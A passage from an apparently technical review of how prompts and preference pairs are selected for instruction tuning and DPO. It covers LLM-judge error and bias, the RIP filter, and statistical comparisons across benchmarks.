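so a perfect judge has $T_{ii} = 1$ for every score. They then assume that an example and its two nearest neighbours in an embedding space have the same true score, which means that any disagreement between their ratings comes from the judge. For example, suppose the true score is 4, and the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. Two neighbours will then get the same rating $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Pang and colleagues work backwards from agreement rates like this one to the error probabilities. They found that GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly between adjacent scores, while the two smaller models made more errors, and Llama the most.

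The assumption that similar examples should get similar ratings is strong. Of two nearly identical questions, one can have a right answer and the other a wrong one, and the method would treat the difference in their ratings as an error. The method also misses any bias that affects neighbours equally. If a judge overrates long examples, it will overrate their long neighbours too, and the agreement will look like accuracy.

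Correcting the ratings improved training, which suggests that at least some of the estimated errors were real. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks for LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on 10,000 examples. The Deita row uses the same ratings as the AlpaGasus row instead of Deita's own scorers, so it mainly tests Deita's diversity filter.

| Selection method | Llama ratings | GPT-4o-mini ratings | GPT-4o-mini ratings, corrected |
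|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| Deita variant | 56.6 | 59.7 | 60.6 |

Random selection averaged 57.4 over three draws, so the Deita variant beats it with one judge and loses to it with another. Testing with a single judge would not have revealed this. The model trained on the longest examples averaged only 50.4, entirely because it did no better than the untrained model on a multilingual test. On the other four benchmarks, it scored slightly higher than random selection.

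A second judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If $r$ ratings each have error variance $s^2$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of $c$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(r-1)c]}{r}.$$

If each rating has error variance $s^2$, averaging ten ratings cuts the variance to $0.10s^2$ when their errors are independent, but only to $0.55s^2$ when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Models from one family probably share more errors than models from different families, so a larger version of the same judge is a poor choice for this check.

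The arithmetic also applies to the criteria that a judge rates. *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two Llama-3 models' ratings of 300 film reviews with the average scores of five people. Averaging ratings on several criteria came closer to the human scores than asking for one overall rating, and criteria that overlapped less gave smaller errors. Too many criteria made the ratings worse, and Li and colleagues chose ten. The best number may differ for chat prompts, but a rubric whose criteria all measure detail is unlikely to be much better than a single rating.

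### Formatting, length and self-preference

Checking scores with a second judge won't reveal a bias that both judges share. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases by showing five judges pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, both responses had the same content, but one used Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In another, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Each number below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer response, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

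| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured Markdown. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted response 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The length results are more mixed. Claude appeared to prefer short answers, but this may be due to chance, because the standard error can be as large as 0.14 with only 50 pairs. When a longer response was more complete, all five judges preferred it in at least 88% of cases. The order of the responses had little effect, although earlier studies had found that it mattered.

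The judges in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may behave differently, but greater capability alone doesn't seem to remove bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, was too, so switching to a reward model does not avoid the problem.

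Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains, a judge may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. Separating bias from a real difference in quality requires an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check. Soumik compared responses from Gemini and Claude and found that judges did not consistently prefer responses from their own model family.

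### Rewriting the prompt

These experiments measured bias in rating responses, so they don't show whether the same judges also overrate a prompt because it has headings, technical vocabulary or three paragraphs of background. The correlation between Deita's complexity score and prompt length makes such a bias plausible but doesn't prove it. Anyone who plans to select prompts by a judge's ratings should therefore test that judge for this bias.

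The rewrite check suggested earlier for complexity scores can also cover formatting and length. Besides rewording each prompt, researchers can write one version with headings and bullet points and another with irrelevant background. They should check that a good response to the original would also be a good response to each rewrite. They can then have the judge rate all the versions, and rate the originals twice to measure how much its ratings vary when the prompt stays the same.

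The result can be summarized with the same kind of measure as in the table above. In an invented example with 300 prompts, adding bullet points raises the score of 120, lowers the score of 30 and leaves 150 unchanged, which gives a bias of $(120-30)/300 = 0.30$. Rating the originals again raises 45 scores and lowers 45, for a bias of zero, so the formatting effect is real. Whether it matters depends on how many prompts cross the selection cut-off, so that number is worth reporting too.

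Clearer formatting can make a prompt better, for instance by separating a pasted document from the question about it, so a small positive result isn't necessarily an error. One way to check is to sample responses to both versions of the prompt and have people compare them.

### When similar judges select and grade

A shared bias does the most damage when one judge selects the training data and a similar judge grades the trained model. Suppose that judge $k$ gives response $y$ the rating

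$$J_k(y) = q(y) + b_k(y),$$

where $q$ is the quality that users would recognise and $b_k$ is the judge's bias. Selecting examples with judge 1 raises both $q$ and $b_1$ in the training data, and the trained model learns to produce more of both. When judge 2 grades that model, the measured gain is $\Delta q + \Delta b_2$. If both judges like bullet points, the second term is positive even when quality has not changed. A random control doesn't solve this, because the model trained on random data has learned less of the shared preference.

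When the judge rates only prompts, its bias affects the grade less directly. The bias matters only if the prompts it favours lead to the kind of responses the grader scores highly, or if those prompts resemble the ones in the benchmark. The rating studies above do not measure this effect.

Results from Ivison and colleagues show that a single judged benchmark can be misleading. The table covers the subsets of 326,000 examples. Only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval, uses a judge, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

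| Selection method | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

IFD beats random selection by 14 points on AlpacaEval but trails it by 12 points in the average score. IFD doesn't use a judge to select data, so the AlpacaEval gain isn't circular, but it shows that a model can score better with a judge while doing worse on most other tests. Ivison and colleagues attribute the pattern to the sources that IFD favours. Answer style may also explain part of the sharp drop on SQuAD, which expects very short answers.

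They came closer to circularity when they had RDS+ choose examples that resembled Arena-Hard prompts, which a language model had helped to pick. With the newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 72.4 with balanced random selection to 84.5, but lowered the average over all seven benchmarks from 74.7 to 67.3. On the older pool, however, the same approach did better than random selection on both measures.

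Judge-based selection can be defended because judges and users often prefer the same things. Both people and GPT-4 preferred the AlpaGasus model to Alpaca and the high-IFD model to the low-IFD one. Many users want structured, detailed answers, and a model that learns to give them has improved in a way that MMLU can't measure. The two people in Soumik's test even shared the judges' preference for Markdown, choosing it slightly more often than not. But the judges' preference is stronger, so a filter that follows them will select for it more than users want. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to use separate criteria and reason step by step, and showing it each pair in both orders, raised its agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points. The best combination of judge and instructions still agreed with people only 71% of the time.

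Having human graders compare a model trained on score-selected data with a matched random control would show how much of a gain reflects preferences that users share. Deita did this, but with only 100 prompts. Its model led by 11 points, and a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five if the two models were equally good. An 80% chance of detecting a real preference of that size would require about 370 prompts.

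## Applying the scores to preference pairs

Nearly all the training results so far come from instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues tested the same kinds of scores on preference pairs in *R.I.P.* (ICML 2025). They filtered the same pool of 20,000 prompts with each score, ran DPO on the remaining data, and evaluated every model on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench. They also introduced Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a filter that selects prompts by the responses they produce. RIP beat every score borrowed from instruction tuning, though a later test casts doubt on the size of its advantage.

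### Fitting each score to preference data

The prompts came from WildChat. After removing non-English prompts and about 70,000 formulaic requests to write image descriptions, Yu and colleagues had 190,000 left. They used 20,000 of these because performance levelled off around that number. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair. Yu and colleagues then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with DPO.

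Scores based only on the prompt could be applied to preference pairs unchanged. Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, judged each prompt as useful or not useful and also rated it on a scale from 0 to 5. Yu and colleagues averaged five ratings per prompt and dropped prompts below a cut-off. This left 4,299 prompts with the yes-or-no judgments and 15,963 with the 0-to-5 ratings.

For InsTag, they used the public tagging model that imitates ChatGPT's tags. They tried minimums of two, three, four and five tags per prompt, each time training on 10,000 random prompts that passed. A minimum of two worked best, so the complexity filter in their main results removes only prompts with a single tag. This filter is very mild compared with the original InsTag selection, which averaged more than 16 tags per example. Their diversity filter ignored tags that were rare in WildChat and allowed at most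 three prompts per tag.

Computing instruction-following difficulty (IFD) and perplexity also requires a response, and Yu and colleagues used the chosen one. They dropped prompts with low values, on the theory that these are easy for the model. As a last baseline, they measured how many words the chosen and rejected responses share and dropped the pairs with the least overlap.

Yu and colleagues used ArmoRM to score each model's answers to 470 separate validation prompts, and used those scores to pick cut-offs and decide when to stop training. They also used ArmoRM to label the pairs and as part of RIP's filter, so the three outside benchmarks are the more important evidence.

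The validation scores give little reason to trust IFD here. Dropping the quarter of prompts with the lowest IFD gave 0.1835, and dropping the quarter with the highest gave 0.1832. If high-IFD prompts were more useful, the second result should have been clearly worse. The reporting is also inconsistent, since Yu and colleagues describe their best IFD filter as keeping the top three-quarters of the pool, about 15,000 prompts, but the model in their main table trained on 9,902.

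They did not test Deita's complexity score.

### Results on three benchmarks

The AlpacaEval 2 column below gives the length-controlled win rate. Before DPO, the Llama model scored 20.9 on AlpacaEval 2, 21.3 on Arena-Hard and 33.1 on WildBench.

| Filter | Text scored | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompt judge, useful or not | Prompt | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
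| Prompt judge, 0 to 5 | Prompt | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag complexity | Prompt | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag diversity | Prompt | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| IFD | Prompt, chosen response | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Perplexity | Prompt, chosen response | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Word overlap | Both responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | Both responses | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

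Most of the improvement comes from DPO itself. Training on all 20,000 prompts, junk included, more than doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

Yu and colleagues conclude that filters from instruction tuning work less well on preference data, noting that all four prompt-only filters lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. But the same filters raised the scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench, so results from those two benchmarks alone would have suggested that prompt scores work.

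The resemblance problem described earlier may explain the split. Removing easy or vague prompts makes the training set more like Arena-Hard and WildBench, but not more like AlpacaEval 2, where simple questions are more common.

Another result suggests that the gains may depend little on which prompts the filters chose. Yu and colleagues trained a model on all 20,000 prompts, without filtering, but replaced the worst response in each pair with one a quarter of the way up the ranking. The model scored 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2, 40.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.5 on WildBench. All three scores are close to those obtained with the 0-to-5 prompt judge.

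All the filters are also compared with the same model, trained on unfiltered data. If that model happened to do badly on Arena-Hard and WildBench, every filter would look good on both.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500, so some of these differences could come from the choice of questions. If every question is simply a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ over $n$ questions has a standard error of

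$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the unfiltered model, this gives $\sqrt{0.484 \times 0.516/805}$, or 1.8 points, on AlpacaEval 2, and $\sqrt{0.379 \times 0.621/500}$, or 2.2 points, on Arena-Hard.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error of both. If the errors are similar in size and have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference has a standard error of about $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. If the errors are independent, a difference must reach about 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.0 on Arena-Hard to be significant at the 5% level. But the errors are probably positively correlated, because both models answer the same questions and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If we guess that $\rho = 0.5$, the thresholds fall to about 3.5 and 4.3 points.

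On AlpacaEval 2, only RIP and InsTag diversity differ from no filtering by more than either threshold. RIP scores 9.4 points higher, and InsTag diversity scores 8.3 points lower. The other prompt-only filters score between 1.0 and 2.9 points lower, which could easily be chance.

On Arena-Hard, no difference reaches 6.0 points. RIP (+5.2), word overlap (+4.7) and IFD (−5.7) pass the lower threshold, and the yes-or-no prompt judge (+4.1) just misses it. Yu and colleagues also give 95% intervals for the Arena-Hard scores, which are about 2 points either way. That is half as wide as the formula implies, perhaps because Arena-Hard's judge can call a tie or a slight preference. Combining the intervals for two scores gives a threshold of about 3 points for the difference between them. The yes-or-no judge passes this threshold, but the 0-to-5 judge (+2.8) and both InsTag filters do not.

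WildBench uses grades instead of wins and losses, so the formula does not apply, and Yu and colleagues report no intervals for it.

These thresholds apply only to the choice of questions. The Llama3-8B experiments on OpenHermes showed that training on a different random subset can change a model's average score by two points, and this table has only one model per filter. The evidence that prompt-only filters hurt preference training is therefore weak, except for InsTag diversity on one benchmark. The evidence that they help is also weak.

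### InsTag against a random half

The *R.I.P.* experiments include one random control, a setting of the InsTag complexity filter that requires at least one tag per prompt. Every prompt has at least one tag, so this setting amounts to drawing 10,000 prompts at random.

| Minimum tags | Validation reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 0.1820 |
| 2 | 0.1826 |
| 3 | 0.1812 |
| 4 | 0.1815 |
| 5 | 0.1818 |

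The best filter beat random selection by 0.0006, and the three stricter filters did worse than random selection. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 8 raised the unfiltered model's reward by 0.0010, and RIP raised it by 0.0067. On this evidence, choosing prompts with more tags is no better than choosing at random.

The diversity filter did little better. Yu and colleagues tried ten versions of it, and eight scored below the random control. The best reached 0.1831, about the same as training on all 20,000 prompts.

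The control also helps in judging RIP. RIP kept fewer than a quarter of the prompts, and Yu and colleagues did not train on a random subset of that size. But a random half scored slightly lower than the full pool, so RIP's gain is unlikely to come from using a smaller dataset. Unfortunately, they evaluated the random half only on the validation set, so we don't know whether the prompt-only filters beat random selection on Arena-Hard.

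### How RIP chooses prompts

RIP relies on the expectation, mentioned earlier, that bad prompts produce worse and more varied responses. It keeps a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ if

$$r(x,y_l) \ge \tau_1, \qquad \text{len}(y_l) \ge \tau_2, \qquad r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \le \tau_3.$$

The worst of the 64 responses must have a fairly high reward and be fairly long, and the reward gap must be small. Yu and colleagues set each threshold at the median across the 20,000 prompts, which gave $\tau_1 = 0.126$ on ArmoRM's scale, $\tau_2 = 1{,}878$ (presumably characters) and $\tau_3 = 0.042$. The rewards and lengths in the next table are invented to show how the rules work together.

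| Prompt | Rejected reward | Rejected length | Reward gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a school trip with a budget and dietary needs | 0.140 | 2,300 | 0.030 | Keep |
| "Make it shorter", with no text attached | 0.080 | 350 | 0.070 | Drop, fails all three |
| "Improve this code", followed by a long script | 0.130 | 2,600 | 0.055 | Drop, gap too large |
| Name the capital of Australia | 0.150 | 40 | 0.010 | Drop, too short |

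RIP removes the last prompt, which a judge of clarity might rate highly, because the answer is short.

An appendix table in *R.I.P.* reverses the third inequality, giving "Reward Gap > 0.042" for both the 8B and the 70B model. This looks like a misprint that would make anyone copying the filter select the wrong prompts. On the validation set, the half of the prompts with small gaps scored 0.1854 and the half with large gaps scored 0.1799. The prompt counts also suggest a misprint. Of the 6,762 prompts that remained after the reward and length rules, 4,538 (67%) also passed the gap rule. A prompt whose worst response has a high reward will usually have a small gap, so a rule that keeps small gaps should pass more than half of these prompts, and a rule that keeps large gaps should pass fewer than half.

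Adding the gap rule to the reward and length rules raised the model's scores on the three benchmarks only slightly, from 57.1, 42.3 and 45.5 to 57.8, 43.1 and 45.6.

Favoring prompts with small gaps, as RIP does, can be consistent with the finding by Xiao and colleagues that a pair works best when its responses lie two standard deviations above and below the mean. They compared different pairs for the same prompts, while RIP compares different prompts. A wide spread of responses can be a bad sign about a prompt even if a well-separated pair is better than a close one for any given prompt.

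Yu and colleagues also tested whether RIP works by finding good prompts or by avoiding very poor rejected responses. They kept every prompt and tried four less extreme choices of rejected response. The best of these reached a validation reward of 0.1842, compared with 0.1830 for the usual pairing and 0.1898 for RIP. The rejected response therefore seems to matter mostly as a clue to the prompt's quality. This is consistent with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve and that better rejected responses do not always help.

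### Junk prompts and good prompts

To see what RIP removes, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct rate WildChat prompts for usefulness, and counted a prompt as low quality if both gave it one of the two worst grades. By this measure, 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts were low quality, compared with 8.9% of those RIP kept. The removed prompts included 804 pieces of film-style dialogue and 279 story excerpts, most with no request attached.

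RIP also removes many prompts that the two judges did not mark as low quality. If those rates hold for the whole pool, about 4,580 of the 20,000 prompts were low quality, and RIP kept about 400 of them. It therefore removed about 4,200 low-quality prompts and 11,300 others, which means that nearly three-quarters of the prompts it rejected were not low quality by the judges' ratings.

RIP also removed nearly every prompt that GPT-4 or the large Llama model refused to answer, because refusals are short and earn low rewards. These made up 12.27% of the pool and 0.00% of RIP's selection. Yu and colleagues suggest that this could make the trained model safer. It could also make the model less safe, since the model sees hardly any pairs in which refusing is the better response. They left safety tests to future work.

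The filter also worked on a larger model. With Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct and 40,000 WildChat prompts, RIP kept 17,725 prompts and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 54.3 to 67.7, the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9 and the WildBench score from 55.3 to 58.8. When the 8B model's responses determined which prompts to keep for the 70B model, the scores were 64.5, 76.7 and 58.6. These are lower than the scores with the 70B model's own responses but still well above those without filtering, so at least part of what RIP measures is a property of the prompt rather than of how one model responds to it.

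RIP's benefit depended heavily on which model supplied the rewards. When the 405B Llama model, rather than ArmoRM, graded the responses, RIP raised AlpacaEval 2 from 40.1 to 44.3, Arena-Hard from 41.1 to 42.5 and WildBench from 42.5 to 43.9. Only the AlpacaEval 2 gain comes near the thresholds for sampling error.

The abstract of *R.I.P.* reports improvements of 9.4%, 8.7% and 9.9% for the 8B model on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench, but the paper's results show gains over no filtering of 9.4, 5.2 and 4.1 points. For the 70B model, the abstract compares RIP's Arena-Hard score with that of the model before DPO (67.5), not with that of DPO on unfiltered prompts (70.5).

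### Whether RIP selects for length

One of RIP's three rules is about length, and judges often favor long answers. If RIP only taught the model to write more, the benchmark gains would be suspect. The next table lists the models by the average length of their AlpacaEval 2 answers, in characters.

| Filter | Answer length | Win rate, not adjusted for length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
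| IFD | 1,655 | 37.6 | 47.6 |
| InsTag complexity | 1,752 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Prompt judge, useful or not | 1,859 | 41.0 | 45.5 |
| InsTag diversity | 1,903 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Perplexity | 1,930 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| Word overlap | 1,978 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| RIP | 2,048 | 57.2 | 57.8 |
| Prompt judge, 0 to 5 | 2,056 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| None | 2,134 | 45.9 | 48.4 |

Among the filters other than RIP, those whose models wrote longer answers always had higher unadjusted win rates. Adjusting for length removes this pattern, so length probably explains most of the differences in unadjusted win rate among these filters.

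RIP is the exception, because longer answers can't explain its gain. Its model's answers are about as long as those of the model trained with the 0-to-5 prompt judge and a little shorter than those of the model trained without filtering, yet its unadjusted win rate is about ten points higher than either of theirs. On Arena-Hard, its answers average 638 tokens, compared with 622 without filtering.

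RIP favours prompts that call for long answers. It removed most of a group of 646 prompts that asked for a very short, clear chat reply. These requests are sound, but good responses to them are short, so they tend to fail the length rule. RIP's selection therefore gives a model few examples of being brief when a user asks for it, and none of the three benchmarks focuses on that skill.

Yu and colleagues also tested each measure alone by keeping half of the prompts and comparing validation rewards. The HelpSteer2 column comes from a dataset with human ratings, and its rewards cannot be compared with those for WildChat.

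| Half of the prompts kept | WildChat | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, no filter | 0.1831 | 0.1458 |
| Longest chosen responses | 0.1828 | 0.1446 |
| Longest rejected responses | 0.1857 | 0.1513 |
| Highest chosen rewards | 0.1839 | 0.1454 |
| Highest rejected rewards | 0.1857 | 0.1470 |
| Smallest reward gaps | 0.1854 | 0.1480 |

Selecting for long rejected responses helped on both datasets, but selecting for long chosen responses did not. If RIP worked only by finding prompts that need long answers, both should have helped. On HelpSteer2, selecting for long rejected responses also made the trained model's answers longer. This doesn't fit one possible explanation for the benefit, that long rejected responses keep the model from learning that longer is better, which predicts shorter answers. The model could learn this from an unfiltered pair because the worst of 64 responses may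 be a one-line refusal, which it can learn to avoid just by writing more.

The validation results suggest that length does not explain all of RIP's gain on WildChat. Keeping the top 40% of prompts by rejected reward, with no length rule, gave 0.1880, nearly three-quarters of RIP's total gain. Yu and colleagues did not run a control that matched RIP's selection on rejected length and task type but otherwise chose prompts at random. Such a control would separate the two effects more cleanly.

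### HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts written by people, each with two responses from a mixture of models. People rated every response for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Neither a reward model nor the trained model produced the pairs, so the dataset is a useful second test.

| Filter | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
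| Prompt judge | 5,376 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

The prompt judge was slightly better than no filtering on all three benchmarks this time, but the differences were within sampling error. RIP's gains of 9.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.2 on Arena-Hard were well beyond sampling error.

However, the best version of RIP on this dataset used neither of its reward rules. It ignored the human ratings and kept the roughly half of prompts whose rejected response was at least 1,303 characters long. The result is therefore evidence that selecting by the length of the rejected response works, not that the full method does. This filter also takes very little compute, since it only counts characters.

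The models' answers also became longer, averaging 1,733 characters with no filtering and 1,941 with RIP. But the prompt judge's model wrote answers almost exactly as long as RIP's (1,947) and scored almost seven points lower on AlpacaEval 2, so answer length again explains little of RIP's lead.

### LIONs and the tenfold larger set

*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by a different team, also found that scores from instruction tuning did little for preference data. The researchers started with 264,000 existing preference pairs from six public datasets. Human raters had labelled about two-thirds of the pairs, and GPT-4 models had labelled the rest. The researchers used each of five methods to select 10,000 pairs, then ran DPO on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google.

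The methods included an AlpaGasus-style quality rating, Deita, and selection of the longest responses. For scores that needed a single response, the researchers used the chosen one, as Yu and colleagues later did for IFD. The other two methods, one from the company Argilla and the researchers' own A2, used the difference in score between the responses. A2 drops pairs whose scores differ by less than two points out of ten, sorts the rest into bands by the size of the difference, and takes the pairs with the best chosen responses from each band.

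Of the five selection methods, which included Deita and AlpaGasus, only A2 was competitive with random selection on both Arena-Hard and a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training on 100,000 random pairs beat all five.

A2 removes pairs with small score gaps and RIP keeps them, but the two rules solve different problems. In the *LIONs* pool, people or GPT-4 chose between responses from many models, and a small gap often means the label is doubtful. Some datasets in the pool had no scores, so the researchers scored them with a reward model that agreed with the existing labels on only 68% of pairs. In the WildChat experiments, ArmoRM picked the best and worst of 64 responses, so even a small gap is the largest among the responses to that prompt.

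The advantage of the larger set is less certain than it sounds. The instruction-tuned model scored 8.8 on Arena-Hard, and DPO raised that to 12.7 with 10,000 random pairs and 14.9 with 100,000. With 500 questions, the last difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 2.2 if the errors are independent. The average on the knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 55.31 to 55.96. *LIONs* used a weaker reference model and a different judge for these Arena-Hard scores, so they are not comparable with those in *R.I.P.*

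The two studies also differ on how much data is enough. Yu and colleagues found that enlarging RIP's selection from 4,538 to 20,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 57.8 to 58.5. In *LIONs*, performance levelled off at a higher point with each larger dataset. The *LIONs* pairs came from other models and covered more kinds of task, so models may have had more to learn from them.

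### Prompt labels tested without a judge

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgments. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead used 14 benchmarks whose answers a program can check, such as maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. They applied Magpie's labels to five public preference datasets and trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO.

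Their point of comparison was TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. The other rows in the table are selections from all five.

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| All of TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Prompt quality and task mix | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Prompt quality and reward | 54.16 | 60.48 |
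| Prompt quality, task mix and reward | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The reward filter removes pairs in which a reward model prefers the rejected response. It removed 20% to 30% of pairs in four of the datasets. Selecting by prompt quality alone gave slightly worse models than TuluDPO, and Qwen scored more than five points lower on school maths problems. Only the two selections that combined prompt quality with reward did better than TuluDPO, and the one that also adjusted the task mix did best.

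Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the signals complement one another. That is plausible, but, like their earlier work on instruction tuning, the comparison lacks a random mixture of equal size. It sets selections drawn from five sources against TuluDPO, which is a single source. More than 75% of the prompts in four of the datasets were already labeled good or excellent, which leaves little for a quality filter to remove.

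### A retest of RIP with two judges

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RIP, retested it later that year. It again trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, but used a different reward model, Athene-RM-8B. It also reduced the reward of longer responses so that the shorter of two similar ones would be preferred.

They simplified the filter by scoring each prompt only by the lowest reward among its responses. A single cut-off for the whole pool had changed the mix of topics, because typical rewards differ between topics. So for synthetic prompts, they had a model write 32 new prompts from each pair of example prompts and kept the highest-scoring one of each 32. They filtered WildChat prompts in a similar way.

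Every model was trained on 5,000 pairs, filtered or not, so this comparison is fairer than the original. Each cell shows the score without RIP, then with it. Self-Instruct and CoT-Self-Instruct both use a model to write new prompts, but in CoT-Self-Instruct the model plans before it writes.

| Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
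|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 49.1, 57.6 | 43.0, 44.5 | 52.7, 59.1 | 42.6, 41.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 52.9, 55.2 | 46.0, 46.1 | 51.8, 55.6 | 39.2, 39.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5, 63.2 | 48.6, 49.4 | 62.0, 60.2 | 46.7, 45.8 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, RIP's gains on WildChat are 8.5 and 6.4 points, close to those in the original study. With GPT-4o, they are 1.5 and −0.9. Across all three kinds of prompt, the average gain is 4.0 points with GPT-4 Turbo and less than 0.2 with GPT-4o.

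*CoT-Self-Instruct* averages the two judges' results and concludes that the filter is effective for every kind of prompt, but the difference between the judges deserves more attention. Both judges compared answers from the same trained models, so the difference can't come from the training data or a lucky run. GPT-4 Turbo seems to reward something in the RIP models' answers that has little effect on GPT-4o's ratings. It could be a real improvement that GPT-4o misses, or a style that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models favor. There is no way to tell without human comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo is also the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2, where RIP had its largest gains over other filters in the original study.

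RIP also did well in a test that needs no judge, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gains. The researchers generated 5,000 reasoning questions with each of the two synthetic methods and trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Average accuracy on four sets of maths and science problems rose from 49.5% to 54.5% when RIP kept 2,254 of the Self-Instruct questions, and from 53.0% to 56.2% when it kept 2,419 of the CoT-Self-Instruct questions. But synthetic questions can have wrong target answers, and RIP may remove many of these errors by filtering out confusing questions, a benefit that DPO pairs from chat prompts would not share.

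## Measuring a prompt by the trained model's own responses

A complexity score comes from the text of a prompt, so it can't reflect how hard the prompt is for a particular model. RIP samples responses from the model and measures those. Two methods from October 2025 also rank prompts this way, and three others from 2025 use rewards or probabilities to rank finished preference pairs. The methods differ in which end of the ranking they keep.

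| Signal | Ranks | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sampled reward | Prompts | Highest means |
| Preference variance | Prompts | Highest variance |
| Validation loss (Selective DPO) | Finished pairs | Lowest losses |
| DPO implicit reward gap | Finished pairs | Smallest gaps |
| Combined reward margins (BeeS) | Finished pairs | Largest margins |

Only a method that ranks prompts can avoid labelling pairs it will later discard. Even the first two methods need several responses to every prompt before ranking it, so they reduce labelling but not sampling.

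### Mean reward as a measure of difficulty

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sample $N$ responses to a prompt and average their rewards:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y_i).$$

A low mean indicates a difficult prompt. Yao Xiao and his co-authors chose ten samples because the distribution of means looked much the same with twenty, but individual prompts could still change rank. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05 as support, though a low p-value in that test is evidence that the two distributions differ.

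The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000. The researchers trained one model with DPO on the hardest quarter, and three more on random subsets of the same size from the other three quarters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
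| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

For Tulu, the three easier subsets scored between 28.15 and 30.83, so luck in sampling can't explain the gap. Tulu's answers were about 40% longer after training on easier prompts, which may account for part of the difference even though the scores are adjusted for length.

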